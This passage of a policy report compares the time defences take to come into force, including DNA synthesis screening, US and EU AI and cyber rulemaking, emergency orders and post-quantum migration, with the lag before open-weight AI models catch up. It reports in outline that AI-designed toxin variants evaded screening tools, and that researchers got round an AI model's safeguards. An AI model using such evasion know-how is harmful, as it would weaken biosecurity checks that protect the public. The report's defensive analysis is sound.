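In the autumn of 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, began to worry that someone could use open-source AI protein-design tools to create versions of known toxins that screening software would not recognise. He and a colleague, Bruce Wittmann, completed an internal report on 27 October 2023, according to Horvitz in *The Paraphrase Project*. They then brought in two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and several makers of screening software.

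Researchers generated about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, including ricin and botulinum toxin, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins. They then ran the variants' DNA sequences through four screening tools.

The tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but differed widely on the variants. *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race* (Schneier) reports that two tools did fairly well, one had mixed results and one let most of the variants through. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one tool flagged only about 23% of the variants.

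Software makers then updated three of the four tools, which raised the average detection rate to 72% of all variants. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues) reports a rate of 97% for the variants predicted by computer to be most likely to work like the original protein. The 97% figure is the better guide to safety, because many of the other variants would probably have been harmless. Nobody knows how many of the 3% that the tools missed would have worked.

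The team took ten months to develop the fix and distribute it to DNA companies worldwide, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. They worked in secret and borrowed methods that software companies use to handle newly discovered flaws. *Science* published the results in October 2025, about two years after the internal report.

Defenders gained no time from the open-weight lag here, because the design tools were already public when Horvitz began. Without an early start, they were exposed for the full ten months, minus the time attackers would have needed to notice the weakness. Microsoft says the project found the weakness before anyone exploited it, so attackers' slowness seems to have helped defenders. Defenders cannot count on that next time, especially if someone who would not have thought of the weakness can learn about it from a general-purpose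 AI model.

### How well the fix has held up

The same team later tested whether the updated tools could recognise the variants from short pieces of their DNA (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*). They divided the DNA for 5,505 of the variants and original proteins into pieces of 25 to 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. They did the same with 1,036 harmless designs to measure false alarms.

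Two of the four tools worked well on pieces as short as about 50 nucleotides without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. Someone has to review each flagged order, so false alarms cost the supplier money and delay legitimate research.

The study found that the updated tools are effective against widely used protein-design software. A separate laboratory experiment with harmless proteins suggested that current design software may struggle to produce a protein that both works and evades the updated tools. The fix therefore works against more than the variants it was built for, which makes it more general than a patch for a single software flaw.

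Screening may not remain effective for much longer, because the tools depend on some resemblance to a known danger, and Wittmann and colleagues expect them to become less effective as design software improves. A tool that predicted what a sequence does would be harder to fool, but none is ready for everyday use. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, warn that because of AI agents, many screening methods may already be inadequate unless updated. Their organisation, Sentinel Bio, has an interest in the subject because it funds work on better screening, but it says it would give screening a lower priority if the method stopped working.

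### From voluntary guidance to a funding rule

Screening in the United States began as a private effort. Scientists made poliovirus synthetically in 2002, and by the middle of that decade private groups had written screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. The government followed several years later:

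| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2010 | The government publishes voluntary guidance |
| 2023 | It revises the guidance, and in October an executive order makes screening a condition of federal research funding |
| 29 April 2024 | The White House science office publishes a framework setting out that condition |
| 5 May 2025 | A new executive order gives agencies 90 days to revise or replace the framework |
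| 3 August 2025 | The 90 days run out without a replacement |
| 5 November 2026 | The White House publishes the new policy |
| October 2027 | The new policy takes full effect |

The 2024 framework shows that a government can write a screening rule quickly. It came out six months after the first executive order, shorter than the seven-month middle window. But it relied mainly on suppliers to declare that they complied, and a new administration ordered its replacement a year later. In June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline for that replacement, Epstein and colleagues still described the path forward as uncertain.

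Opposition to screening is unlikely to be the main reason for the delay. The administration called screening a critical safeguard in its AI Action Plan, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

The new policy is stronger than the one it replaces. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a tool that NIST has tested. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years.

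*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains the penalties. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. NTI is a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks and has long supported screening.

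The 2024 framework recommended that screening tools be able to recognise pieces of 50 nucleotides by October 2026. Because of the delay, the new policy will not fully enforce that length until a year later. All four tools in the Microsoft-led study could already do this for unaltered dangerous sequences in tests reported in 2025, more than two years before full enforcement.

Even October 2027 may be optimistic, because the policy makes NIST's work depend on available funding. NIST has to write the standards, test the tools and maintain the list of dangerous sequences. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts the money will arrive in time, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a news report in *Science*.

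### A law for every supplier

The new policy does not cover private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. A supplier that sells only to them does not have to screen orders, and skipping the checks saves it money. A future administration could also rewrite the policy, as the last two have done with their predecessors' rules.

Congress could close these gaps with a law. A bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every supplier that sells to American customers to screen orders and to undergo audits and tests in which evaluators try to get dangerous orders through. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. Neither had become law by mid-November 2026, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January.

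The bills have unusually broad support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers have a commercial reason as well as a safety one, since a law would impose the cost of screening on competitors that skip it now.

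NTI hopes for a law early in the next Congress, followed by binding rules from the Commerce Department within a year. On that timetable, the rules would arrive in early 2028 at the soonest, and suppliers would probably need time after that to comply.

Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep their American customers. This seems plausible for large exporters, but a supplier that sells only in its own country would have no such incentive.

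### How the two efforts fit the windows

The table compares the software fix and the new US policy with the three reference windows. It again assumes no early start and no adoption delay. The middle row shows what would have happened if agencies had met the 90-day deadline and then phased the policy in over the same 340 days.

| Defence | Time taken | 4-month window | 7-month window | 18-month window |
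|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fix | 10 months | 6 months late | 3 months late | 8 months early |
| US policy, had agencies met the deadline | 14 months | 10 months late | 7 months late | 4 months early |
| US policy, on its actual timetable | 29 months | 25 months late | 22 months late | 11 months late |

Neither the software fix nor the policy fits within the short or middle window. The attacker's laboratory work could easily last as long as the software fix's delay of three to six months, but probably not as long as the policy's delay of about two years.

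The assumption that defenders wait for the closed model is too harsh on the policy, because screening is useful against many abilities and governments can begin early. Suppose a closed model first gives serious help with biological weapons in June 2027, and an open-weight model matches it four months later. The policy process would have had a 25-month early start, and its exposure would be

$$29 - (25 + 4 + 0) = 0 \text{ months}$$

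The rule would take full effect just as the open model came out, but only for researchers with federal funding. If the dangerous ability came a year earlier, in June 2026, the rule would be 12 months late. The 15 months that agencies lost after their deadline could therefore easily determine whether the rule takes effect in time.

### Whether few suppliers make a defence quicker

Screening should be faster to improve than most defences because a few companies can protect everyone else. When a supplier updates its screening software, the update applies to all its customers' orders at once. With Log4j, by contrast, thousands of organisations had to find the flawed component and install the fix themselves.

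The ten-month record only modestly supports this argument. The emergency repair of PHP took 71 days, and judging by other software flaws, organisations then need roughly four to 16 months to patch 90% of affected machines. The total is about six to 18 months, and the DNA software fix falls within this range. Microsoft does not say how many suppliers had installed the fix after ten months, so the comparison may make the fix look better than it was.

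The fix was probably faster to distribute because few participants were involved. Horvitz and Wittmann could deal directly with the chief executives of two leading suppliers, and the team needed to update only a few tools. Much of the ten months presumably went into understanding a new kind of problem and finding people they could trust with it. A second fix could be considerably faster now that the group and its procedures exist, but there are no dates yet to test this.

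The small number of suppliers is less of an advantage in making and enforcing law. The US government enforces its policy through research grants, so the policy formally binds the many laboratories that buy DNA rather than the few companies that sell it. A law that applied directly to suppliers would make better use of their small number, but Congress would have to pass it first, and having few suppliers does little to speed that up.

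A larger problem is that an attacker can choose the supplier, so a single DNA supplier that fails to screen endangers everyone, whereas an organisation that fails to patch its software mostly endangers itself and its customers. Ticong reported in 2025 that some suppliers still do not screen at all. Suppliers that do screen can also make mistakes. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC), MIT researchers ordered and received all the genetic material needed to recreate the 1918 influenza virus in a test reported in 2024.

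There is no reliable current figure for the share of the market that screens voluntarily. Sentinel Bio's goal for 2030 is that more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines should screen both orders and customers. It also wants 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% of companies screened and nine in ten of those recognised a particular dangerous order, a company picked at random would stop it with a probability of

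$$0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$$

An attacker who knew which companies did not screen could avoid the other 80%. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants policies and public disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This uncertainty makes partial coverage more useful, since an attacker who guesses wrong may be reported to the police. Outsiders would also find it harder to check whether coverage is improving.

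Kevin Esvelt of MIT sees a further gap in the new policy, because an attacker might split an order among several suppliers so that none of them sees the danger. The policy's reporting rules could help if the authorities compare reports from different companies, but companies won't report an order that no tool flags. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that researchers can modify existing DNA without ordering a dangerous sequence from anyone. She regards screening as one measure among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

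Benchtop synthesisers weaken the advantage of having few suppliers, because a laboratory can make its own DNA and there may be no outside company to examine the order. The 2023 guidance advised manufacturers of these machines to check sequences before synthesis, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*. The new American policy requires new machines sold to federally funded laboratories to block any job that an approved screening tool has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

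A small number of manufacturers can carry out that requirement, but it does not cover the many machines already in use. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins, so replacement will depend on individual laboratories, much as patching depends on individual owners. Monrad and colleagues consider secure benchtop machines necessary for their 2030 goals, but as far as they can tell, nobody works on the problem full-time.

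## Rulemaking: the US cyber-incident reporting rule and the EU AI Act

Rules that bind whole industries usually take years to come into force, longer than most estimates of the open-weight lag. In March 2022 the US Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, but as of December 2026 the requirement has still not taken effect. The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect more than four years after the Act was proposed, and the EU could not enforce them for another year.

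Governments can also act within days. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline three days after their release. Governments acted fastest when they used existing powers to give a few recipients a simple instruction.

### A reporting law still waiting for its rule

Before 2022 the US government mostly relied on victims to report cyberattacks voluntarily. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require operators of services such as power, water and hospitals to tell CISA about a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA can then warn other likely targets.

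Congress left CISA to decide exactly who must report and which incidents count, so the duty starts only when CISA's own rule takes effect:

| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The president signs the law | 15 March 2022 | |
| CISA publishes a proposed rule | 4 April 2024 | almost 25 months |
| Public comment closes | 3 July 2024 | 3 months |
| CISA sends the final rule to the White House | 1 October 2026 | 27 months |
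| White House review still under way | 10 November 2026 | 40 days |

Drafting took two years partly because an agency must also estimate a rule's costs and benefits, justify any new paperwork and study the effects on small organisations. Officials interviewed for *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a study by Congress's audit office, GAO, said the paperwork and small-business requirements needed the most resources. CISA also had to consider many organisations, since it estimated that its proposal would apply to about 316,000.

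Anyone can object to a proposed rule during public comment, and the agency has to answer the important objections or a court may later strike the rule down. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that many comments on CISA's proposal asked for a narrower scope, less work and a closer fit with other federal reporting rules. The last request seems to have had some effect. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements (*White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, Federal News Network, 2026).

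CISA missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final rule. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) mentions a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, as another source of delay. CISA then sent the rule for review a day after the September target for finalizing it.

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office, reviews important rules before agencies publish them. The law firm Wiley points out in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that this review gives outsiders another chance to argue for changes. They have reason to try, because GAO checked 12 rules and found that review had led to changes in 10 of them.

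If review and publication take the average time, the reporting duty would begin in early March 2027, almost five years after the law, unless CISA sets a later compliance date. Reviews typically take about two and a half months, according to *Chapter 6* of the Competitive Enterprise Institute's annual survey of federal regulation, so this one would end in mid-December. The Regulatory Review's *Predicting Regulatory Delay* found that publication took another 17 days on average for 491 major rules. After publication, a rule must normally wait at least 30 days before it takes effect, or 60 days if it is a major rule, as the March estimate assumes.

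Opponents could still sue once the rule is final, and a judge could suspend it while the case continues. Lawsuits are less common than officials often assume. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese put the share of the US Environmental Protection Agency's rules that are challenged in court at 26%, or 35% for its significant rules, compared with the long-repeated figure of 80%.

Japan could show how sharply breaches rose in October 2026 because its privacy regulator had a count of reports. The delay in the US rule has left CISA without a comparable count for private companies, since only federal civilian agencies have to report to it. If CISA had met its 2025 deadline, the rule could have been in force for months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

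### How long federal rules usually take

Studies of rulemaking give different average durations, mainly because they count from different starting points. GAO examined 16 rules from start to finish and found an average of about four years, ranging from about one year to nearly 14, but warned that its sample did not represent all rules. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016) used more than 20 years of government data and found an average of 2.4 years for economically significant rules, the ones with the largest effects. The average for those completed in 2015 was 3.4 years.

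The process looks much faster when measured from the agency's published proposal. The political scientists Jason and Susan Yackee found a median of 12 months from proposal to final rule, according to The Regulatory Review's *Scholars laud rulemaking’s efficiency*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives a similar median of 401 days. About 46% of the rules it counted took less than a year, and about 11% took more than five years. An unofficial tracker, frtracker.app's *Regulatory Velocity*, shows a median of 168 days for 100 recent rules, but that is a small sample over six months.

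Public Citizen wants stronger regulation and Cato wants less, so each has a reason to prefer its own way of counting. The longer count is usually the right one to compare with the open-weight lag. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, a reply to the Yackees, notes that courts expect a proposed rule to be nearly final. Agencies therefore have to do much of the work before they publish the proposal, and the shorter count leaves that work out.

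CISA's rule has spent 32 months between proposal and final rule, well over twice the usual time, but the length of the whole process is fairly ordinary. It has taken 4.7 years so far, and Public Citizen found an average of 4.4 years for economically significant rules on which the agency asked for public input before writing a proposal, as CISA did in September 2022.

Removing the White House review would not speed up rulemaking much. The review takes two and a half months, about 9% of the 2.4-year average for a rule, and Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) put its share at 3% to 9%. Removing it may save more time than that, because agencies also spend time preparing for the review, but there are no data on how much.

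AI could probably speed up the drafting, the cost estimates and the sorting of comments. But a 90-day comment period and a 60-day wait before a major rule takes effect add up to five months, which is longer than the short window. An agency can shorten or skip these steps if it shows good cause, such as an emergency, but doing so makes it more likely to lose in court.

### The EU AI Act and its late standards

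In the EU, the European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments then have to agree on the text. The AI Act's duties and enforcement powers start at different times:

| Date | Step | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the main terms | 32 months |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 months |
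| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | 51 months |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 months |

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. Their developers have to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models also have to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine developers that don't comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

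Counting from April 2021 somewhat overstates the delay, because the original proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made them a central issue. Counting from that release, the duties took 32 months and the enforcement powers 44, both still far longer than the 18-month window.

The Commission's powers began less than four weeks before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Restricting a model's access to the EU market is most useful before publication, since it does not affect copies people have already downloaded.

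Other parts of the Act have taken longer. Its strictest duties for the use of AI apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The Act describes these duties in broad terms, such as that a system must be accurate enough for its purpose and that a person must be able to oversee it. Technical standards are supposed to explain what that means in practice, and a company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law.

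In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Companies faced the prospect of legal duties in August 2026 without the standards for meeting them, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement. Most of the high-risk duties would begin by December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices by August 2028. If the duties began on those dates, they would take effect 80 to 88 months after the Act was first proposed.

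Standards are slow partly because companies, governments and other groups have to agree on details that the law left open. Leaving those details out made the law easier to pass, but it moved much of the delay to the standard-setting stage. Similarly, Congress passed a short law on cyber-incident reporting and left CISA to decide who had to report.

For general-purpose models, the Commission used a quicker substitute for standards, a voluntary code of practice drafted by independent experts. Developers can sign it to show how they comply. The code was due in May 2025 and came out in July, three weeks before the duties began. A code for a few dozen developers was probably easier to write than standards for every high-risk use of AI, and developers could start following it before the Commission could fine anyone.

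### Measures that took days or months

A legislature can move faster when it asks a few companies for something narrow, as California did with SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, the governor signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, just under 12 months after its introduction. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so they cover only a handful of developers.

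Wiener had introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. Counted from that bill's introduction, SB 53 took 23 months to take effect, longer than the 18-month window. It also required less than SB 1047, and several companies were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, so they had less reason to oppose SB 53 and less to change when it passed.

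CISA's emergency directives are much faster than rulemaking. On 13 December 2020, the day the public learned that attackers had hidden a back door in SolarWinds' network software, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected products immediately and report back by noon the next day. In September 2025 it gave agencies about a day to check certain Cisco firewalls for signs of a break-in. Congress had already given the government this power over its own agencies, so CISA did not have to write a rule or invite comments.

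Requiring agencies to act quickly doesn't guarantee that they comply. In September 2026, Federal News Network reported an inspector general's finding that government cyber directives "lack teeth". The directives also don't cover the schools, hospitals and companies that make up most of the victims in recent attacks.

The order against Anthropic was the fastest of all. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026 (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). Fable 5 was widely available, but only selected organisations could use the more advanced Mythos 5. That Friday afternoon, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone the same day (for the timing, see ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). It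 presumably had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

Anthropic later said the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex (2026). The government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again after two weeks and withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*.

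The government could move this quickly because export law already let it impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. Whether that power covered this case is doubtful. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, explains that export rules apply when someone releases controlled technology to a foreigner, but a person who sends a prompt to Fable never receives its weights or code. The section the government cited also concerns military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, while the order covered nearly all foreigners. A lawsuit followed within 11 days.

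The order is also a poor model for open weights. It worked because one company controlled every copy in public use. The order may have made it harder for foreign developers to copy Fable's abilities by training on its answers, which could lengthen the lag, but 18 days is too short for much effect. Defenders also lost access to both models. Even after the order ended, Anthropic had to arrange with the government when Glasswing's foreign partners could use Mythos 5.

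| Measure | Who had to act | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | one company | the same day |
| CISA's SolarWinds directive | federal civilian agencies | the same day |
| SB 53 | a handful of large developers | under 12 months |
| AI Act, general-purpose duties | developers serving the EU market | 51 months |
| CISA's reporting rule | about 316,000 organisations | over 56 months, still not in effect |

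The number of recipients probably doesn't fully explain these differences. SB 53 and the AI Act's general-purpose duties both apply to relatively few developers, but the AI Act's duties took over four times as long. They were part of a much larger law, and 27 governments and a parliament had to agree on all of it.

### Writing the rule before the ability appears

Supporters of regulation can reply that governments can write a rule before a dangerous ability appears and have it take effect when a model passes a certain test or an attack meets certain conditions. Most of the lead time would then pass before the rule was needed.

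A rule can be ready in time if the government starts early enough. Suppose a major rule takes 29 months to write, close to Public Citizen's average, and two more to take effect. To be ready when an open-weight model matches a closed model's ability, the agency has to start 27 months before the closed model shows that ability if the lag is four months, 24 months before if it is seven, and 13 months before if it is 18. For Mythos Preview and a four-month lag, the agency would have had to start in January 2024.

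In January 2024, an agency would have struggled to write a good rule for Mythos Preview, because the best public models were then far less capable at hacking. The agency could have foreseen more AI-assisted attacks in general, but it could not easily have known which model abilities to test for or how fast attackers would become.

Congress passed CIRCIA four years before Mythos Preview, but the rule was still late because CISA did not finish it. The 72-hour reporting limit also dates from a time of slower attacks. In the PaperCut campaign, the attacker's first and last recorded break-ins were about 45 hours apart. If the first victim had noticed at once and used the full 72 hours, its report would have arrived more than a day after the last recorded one. Such a report would still help investigators and show how attacks are changing, but it would have come too late to warn PaperCut's other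 customers.

The EU's experience supports the same worry about acting too early. If the EU had passed the 2021 proposal within a year, the law would have had no separate duties for general-purpose models. The slow negotiations gave lawmakers time to notice the omission.

The final Act contains a trigger set in advance. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, and so places stricter duties on its developer, if training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Developers therefore know before release whether a model qualifies. But as training becomes more efficient, later models can reach the same ability with fewer operations and stay below the threshold. Open-weight models that follow the frontier are the most likely to benefit. The Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission change the threshold without a new law and add individual models that fall below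 it.

A new government can also withdraw a rule before anyone needs it. In January 2025 the Biden administration published an export rule that would have added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the list of controlled technology. The Trump administration rescinded it in May, saying it "stifled American innovation". When officials wanted to restrict Fable a year later, the list did not include model weights, so they had to use a power poorly suited to the purpose. The withdrawn rule might not have helped much, since it covered the export of weights and Fable's users never received them. It also exempted models with published weights.

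CISA's new patching deadlines are a more promising example. They depend on the flaw and the machine, so CISA doesn't have to predict which AI model will make attacks easier. If attackers automate more of their work, the shorter deadlines will apply to more flaws without new rulemaking. Incident reporting could work the same way, with a much shorter deadline for attacks that are spreading quickly.

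Someone has to decide when a model has met a trigger based on AI abilities, and that decision can be wrong or slow. The Fable order was a false alarm that took the model away from every user over a problem that the government and Anthropic settled in under three weeks. Developers may also avoid the test. An executive order that President Trump signed ten days before the Fable order let the government examine advanced models for up to a month before release, but developers could decline.

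### Which rules fit in four, seven and eighteen months

| Window | Rules that can take effect in time | Closest examples |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Orders under existing powers to one company or to the government's own agencies | The Fable order and CISA's emergency directives |
| 7 months | Conditions attached to government money; narrow duties added to a bill that legislators are already considering | The 2024 framework for DNA screening, published in six months; SB 53, less than six months after an amendment added its main duties |
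| 18 months | A narrow law for a few large companies; a federal rule whose proposal is ready at the start | SB 53 as a whole; the median of 12 to 13 months from proposal to final rule |
| None of these | A new rule for a whole industry; duties that depend on unwritten technical standards | CISA's reporting rule; the AI Act's high-risk duties |

The seven-month row is the least certain, because neither government could have moved so fast on an unfamiliar problem. The screening framework drew on years of voluntary guidance, and SB 53's amendment built on the debate over SB 1047 and a report by experts the governor had appointed.

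Most of these dates mark when a rule takes effect, and organisations may need more time to comply. A developer can publish a safety plan in weeks, but a hospital that has to replace old equipment may need several years. Even a rule issued on the first day of the window could therefore leave the hospital unprotected at the end.

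## Post-quantum encryption: adopting a new standard

In 2016 NIST asked cryptographers to propose encryption methods that a quantum computer could not break. It published the first standards in August 2024 and plans to stop allowing the old methods after 2035. The whole transition would take 19 years, more than ten times as long as the 18-month window.

A few browser makers and network companies took only roughly 20 months to move about half of the web traffic that one large network measures to post-quantum encryption. Most governments and device makers have far more left to do. In December 2026, US officials told them to hurry because AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption in use today.

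### What a quantum computer could break

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers have to agree on a secret key even though someone on the network may be listening. They do this with public-key cryptography, which relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but recovering them from the result can take too long to be practical. RSA, a widely used method, depends on this problem, and elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a different one.

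In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one that large. Most industry experts expect someone to build one, possibly as soon as the 2030s (GAO, *Quantum Computing*, 2026). Microsoft has warned that this could happen within five years (Coker, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, 2026).

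Such a machine would defeat two kinds of protection. Key establishment, the step in which two computers agree on a secret key, keeps their messages private. Digital signatures prove who sent a message or wrote a software update, so an attacker who could forge them could impersonate a bank or make a device install a malicious update.

Post-quantum methods run on ordinary computers but rely on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, even with a quantum computer. NIST's main standards are ML-KEM for key establishment and ML-DSA for signatures. Both use lattices, which are regular grids of points. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy in two dimensions but extremely hard in the hundreds of dimensions these standards use. A third standard, SLH-DSA, produces signatures without lattices, as a fallback in case someone breaks the lattice-based methods.

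The new methods are about as fast as the old ones but take up more space. Regenscheid (2026), of NIST, reports that a signature from the smallest version of ML-DSA takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 for a common version of RSA. The extra size is easy for a laptop to handle but may be a serious problem for satellite navigation signals and for cars that exchange short radio messages.

### Nineteen years in four stages

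| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the methods | December 2016 to July 2022 | 5 years 7 months |
| Writing the first standards | July 2022 to August 2024 | 2 years 1 month |
| Building and testing products | from August 2024 for the final standards | over 2 years so far |
| Replacing what is installed | until 2030 for the most important US federal systems and 2035 for the rest | 6 to 11 years after the standards |

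The first stage was slow because nobody can prove that these methods are secure, so cryptographers come to trust one only after many people have tried and failed to break it. In 2022, two researchers broke SIKE, a method NIST was still considering, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. If NIST had rushed SIKE into a standard, organisations would have had to replace it almost at once.

The work went faster after NIST chose the algorithms. It published draft standards in August 2023 and final versions less than a year later. NIST is still assessing more signature methods, and its publication list, *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, includes a May 2026 report on the second round of that assessment.

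Developers then had to add the standards to software libraries, network protocols and security chips. The US government also tests encryption products before its agencies use them, and this testing may have become harder. NIST has lost more than 700 jobs since 2025, including 89 at the laboratory that does the testing, according to CyberScoop (2026).

NIST published its final timetable for retiring the old methods on 27 October 2026, almost two years after the draft. According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, though organisations can generally keep using deprecated methods at their own risk. After 2035 NIST will disallow the old methods altogether. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) also gives NIST's estimate that adoption across all deployed technology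 could take 10 to 20 years. Counting from the first standards in 2024, adoption would finish between 2034 and 2044, so the 2035 deadline is close to the optimistic end.

The most important federal systems have earlier deadlines. An executive order of June 2026 requires them to use post-quantum key establishment by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. In *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the White House budget director, Vought (2026), told agencies to spend 2026 and 2027 mostly planning and listing where they use encryption, and to run pilots in 2027 and 2028. Their plans were due 120 days later, on 22 October, and had to follow NIST's timetable. NIST published the final version of the timetable five days after the plans were due.

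### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of whether a migration will finish in time. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years the migration takes, and z the number of years until the attack exists. There is a problem if

$$x + y > z$$

The first term is there because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a quantum computer exists. The NSA, the US agency that breaks codes and protects classified networks, believes that adversaries are already collecting data to decrypt later.

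Suppose a government department holds records that must stay secret for ten years, finishes its migration in nine years, at the end of 2035, and faces a quantum computer in ten years, at the end of 2036. Then

$$10 + 9 - 10 = 9 \text{ years}$$

A record that the department sends just before it finishes adopting the new standard has to stay secret until the end of 2045, but an attacker could read it nine years before then. The department could avoid the problem entirely only if it had already finished, because z − x is zero. Finishing by the end of 2030 would still leave a shortfall of four years.

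Signatures can usually be replaced later. An attacker gains little by forging a signature that nobody relies on any more, so x is often close to zero. In the same example, a department that replaces its signatures by the end of 2031 would be five years early. This is a good reason for the executive order to put key establishment first.

When x, the time that data must stay secret, is zero, Mosca's test subtracts the defence's lead time (the migration time y) from the preparation window (z), just as the test for the open-weight lag does. Stored data makes Mosca's test stricter because new encryption can't protect messages that an attacker has already copied, whereas a patch installed the day before an attack still protects the machine.

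Attackers are also waiting for different things in the two comparisons. A quantum computer is physical hardware, so the open-weight lag has little direct effect on when criminals get one. But if an ordinary computer can exploit a weakness in today's encryption, attackers need only the method, and an open-weight model might eventually find it. In that case z could be months instead of years.

### Who has switched

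Web traffic was the first to adopt post-quantum encryption. Google turned on post-quantum key establishment by default in Chrome in the spring of 2024, using a draft method. It switched Chrome to the final ML-KEM standard that November, three months after NIST published it. Cloudflare, which already supported the draft on its servers, reported in March 2024 that just under 2% of its connections using the latest security protocol had post-quantum protection. By late October 2025, more than half of its traffic from human users had it. The two measures differ slightly, but far too little to explain the increase.

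The protocol that secures web connections, TLS 1.3, made this possible because it lets the two sides negotiate:

1. The browser offers the server both an old method and a new one.
2. A server that supports the new method replies with its part of both exchanges.
3. Each side calculates two shared secrets and combines them into the key for the session.

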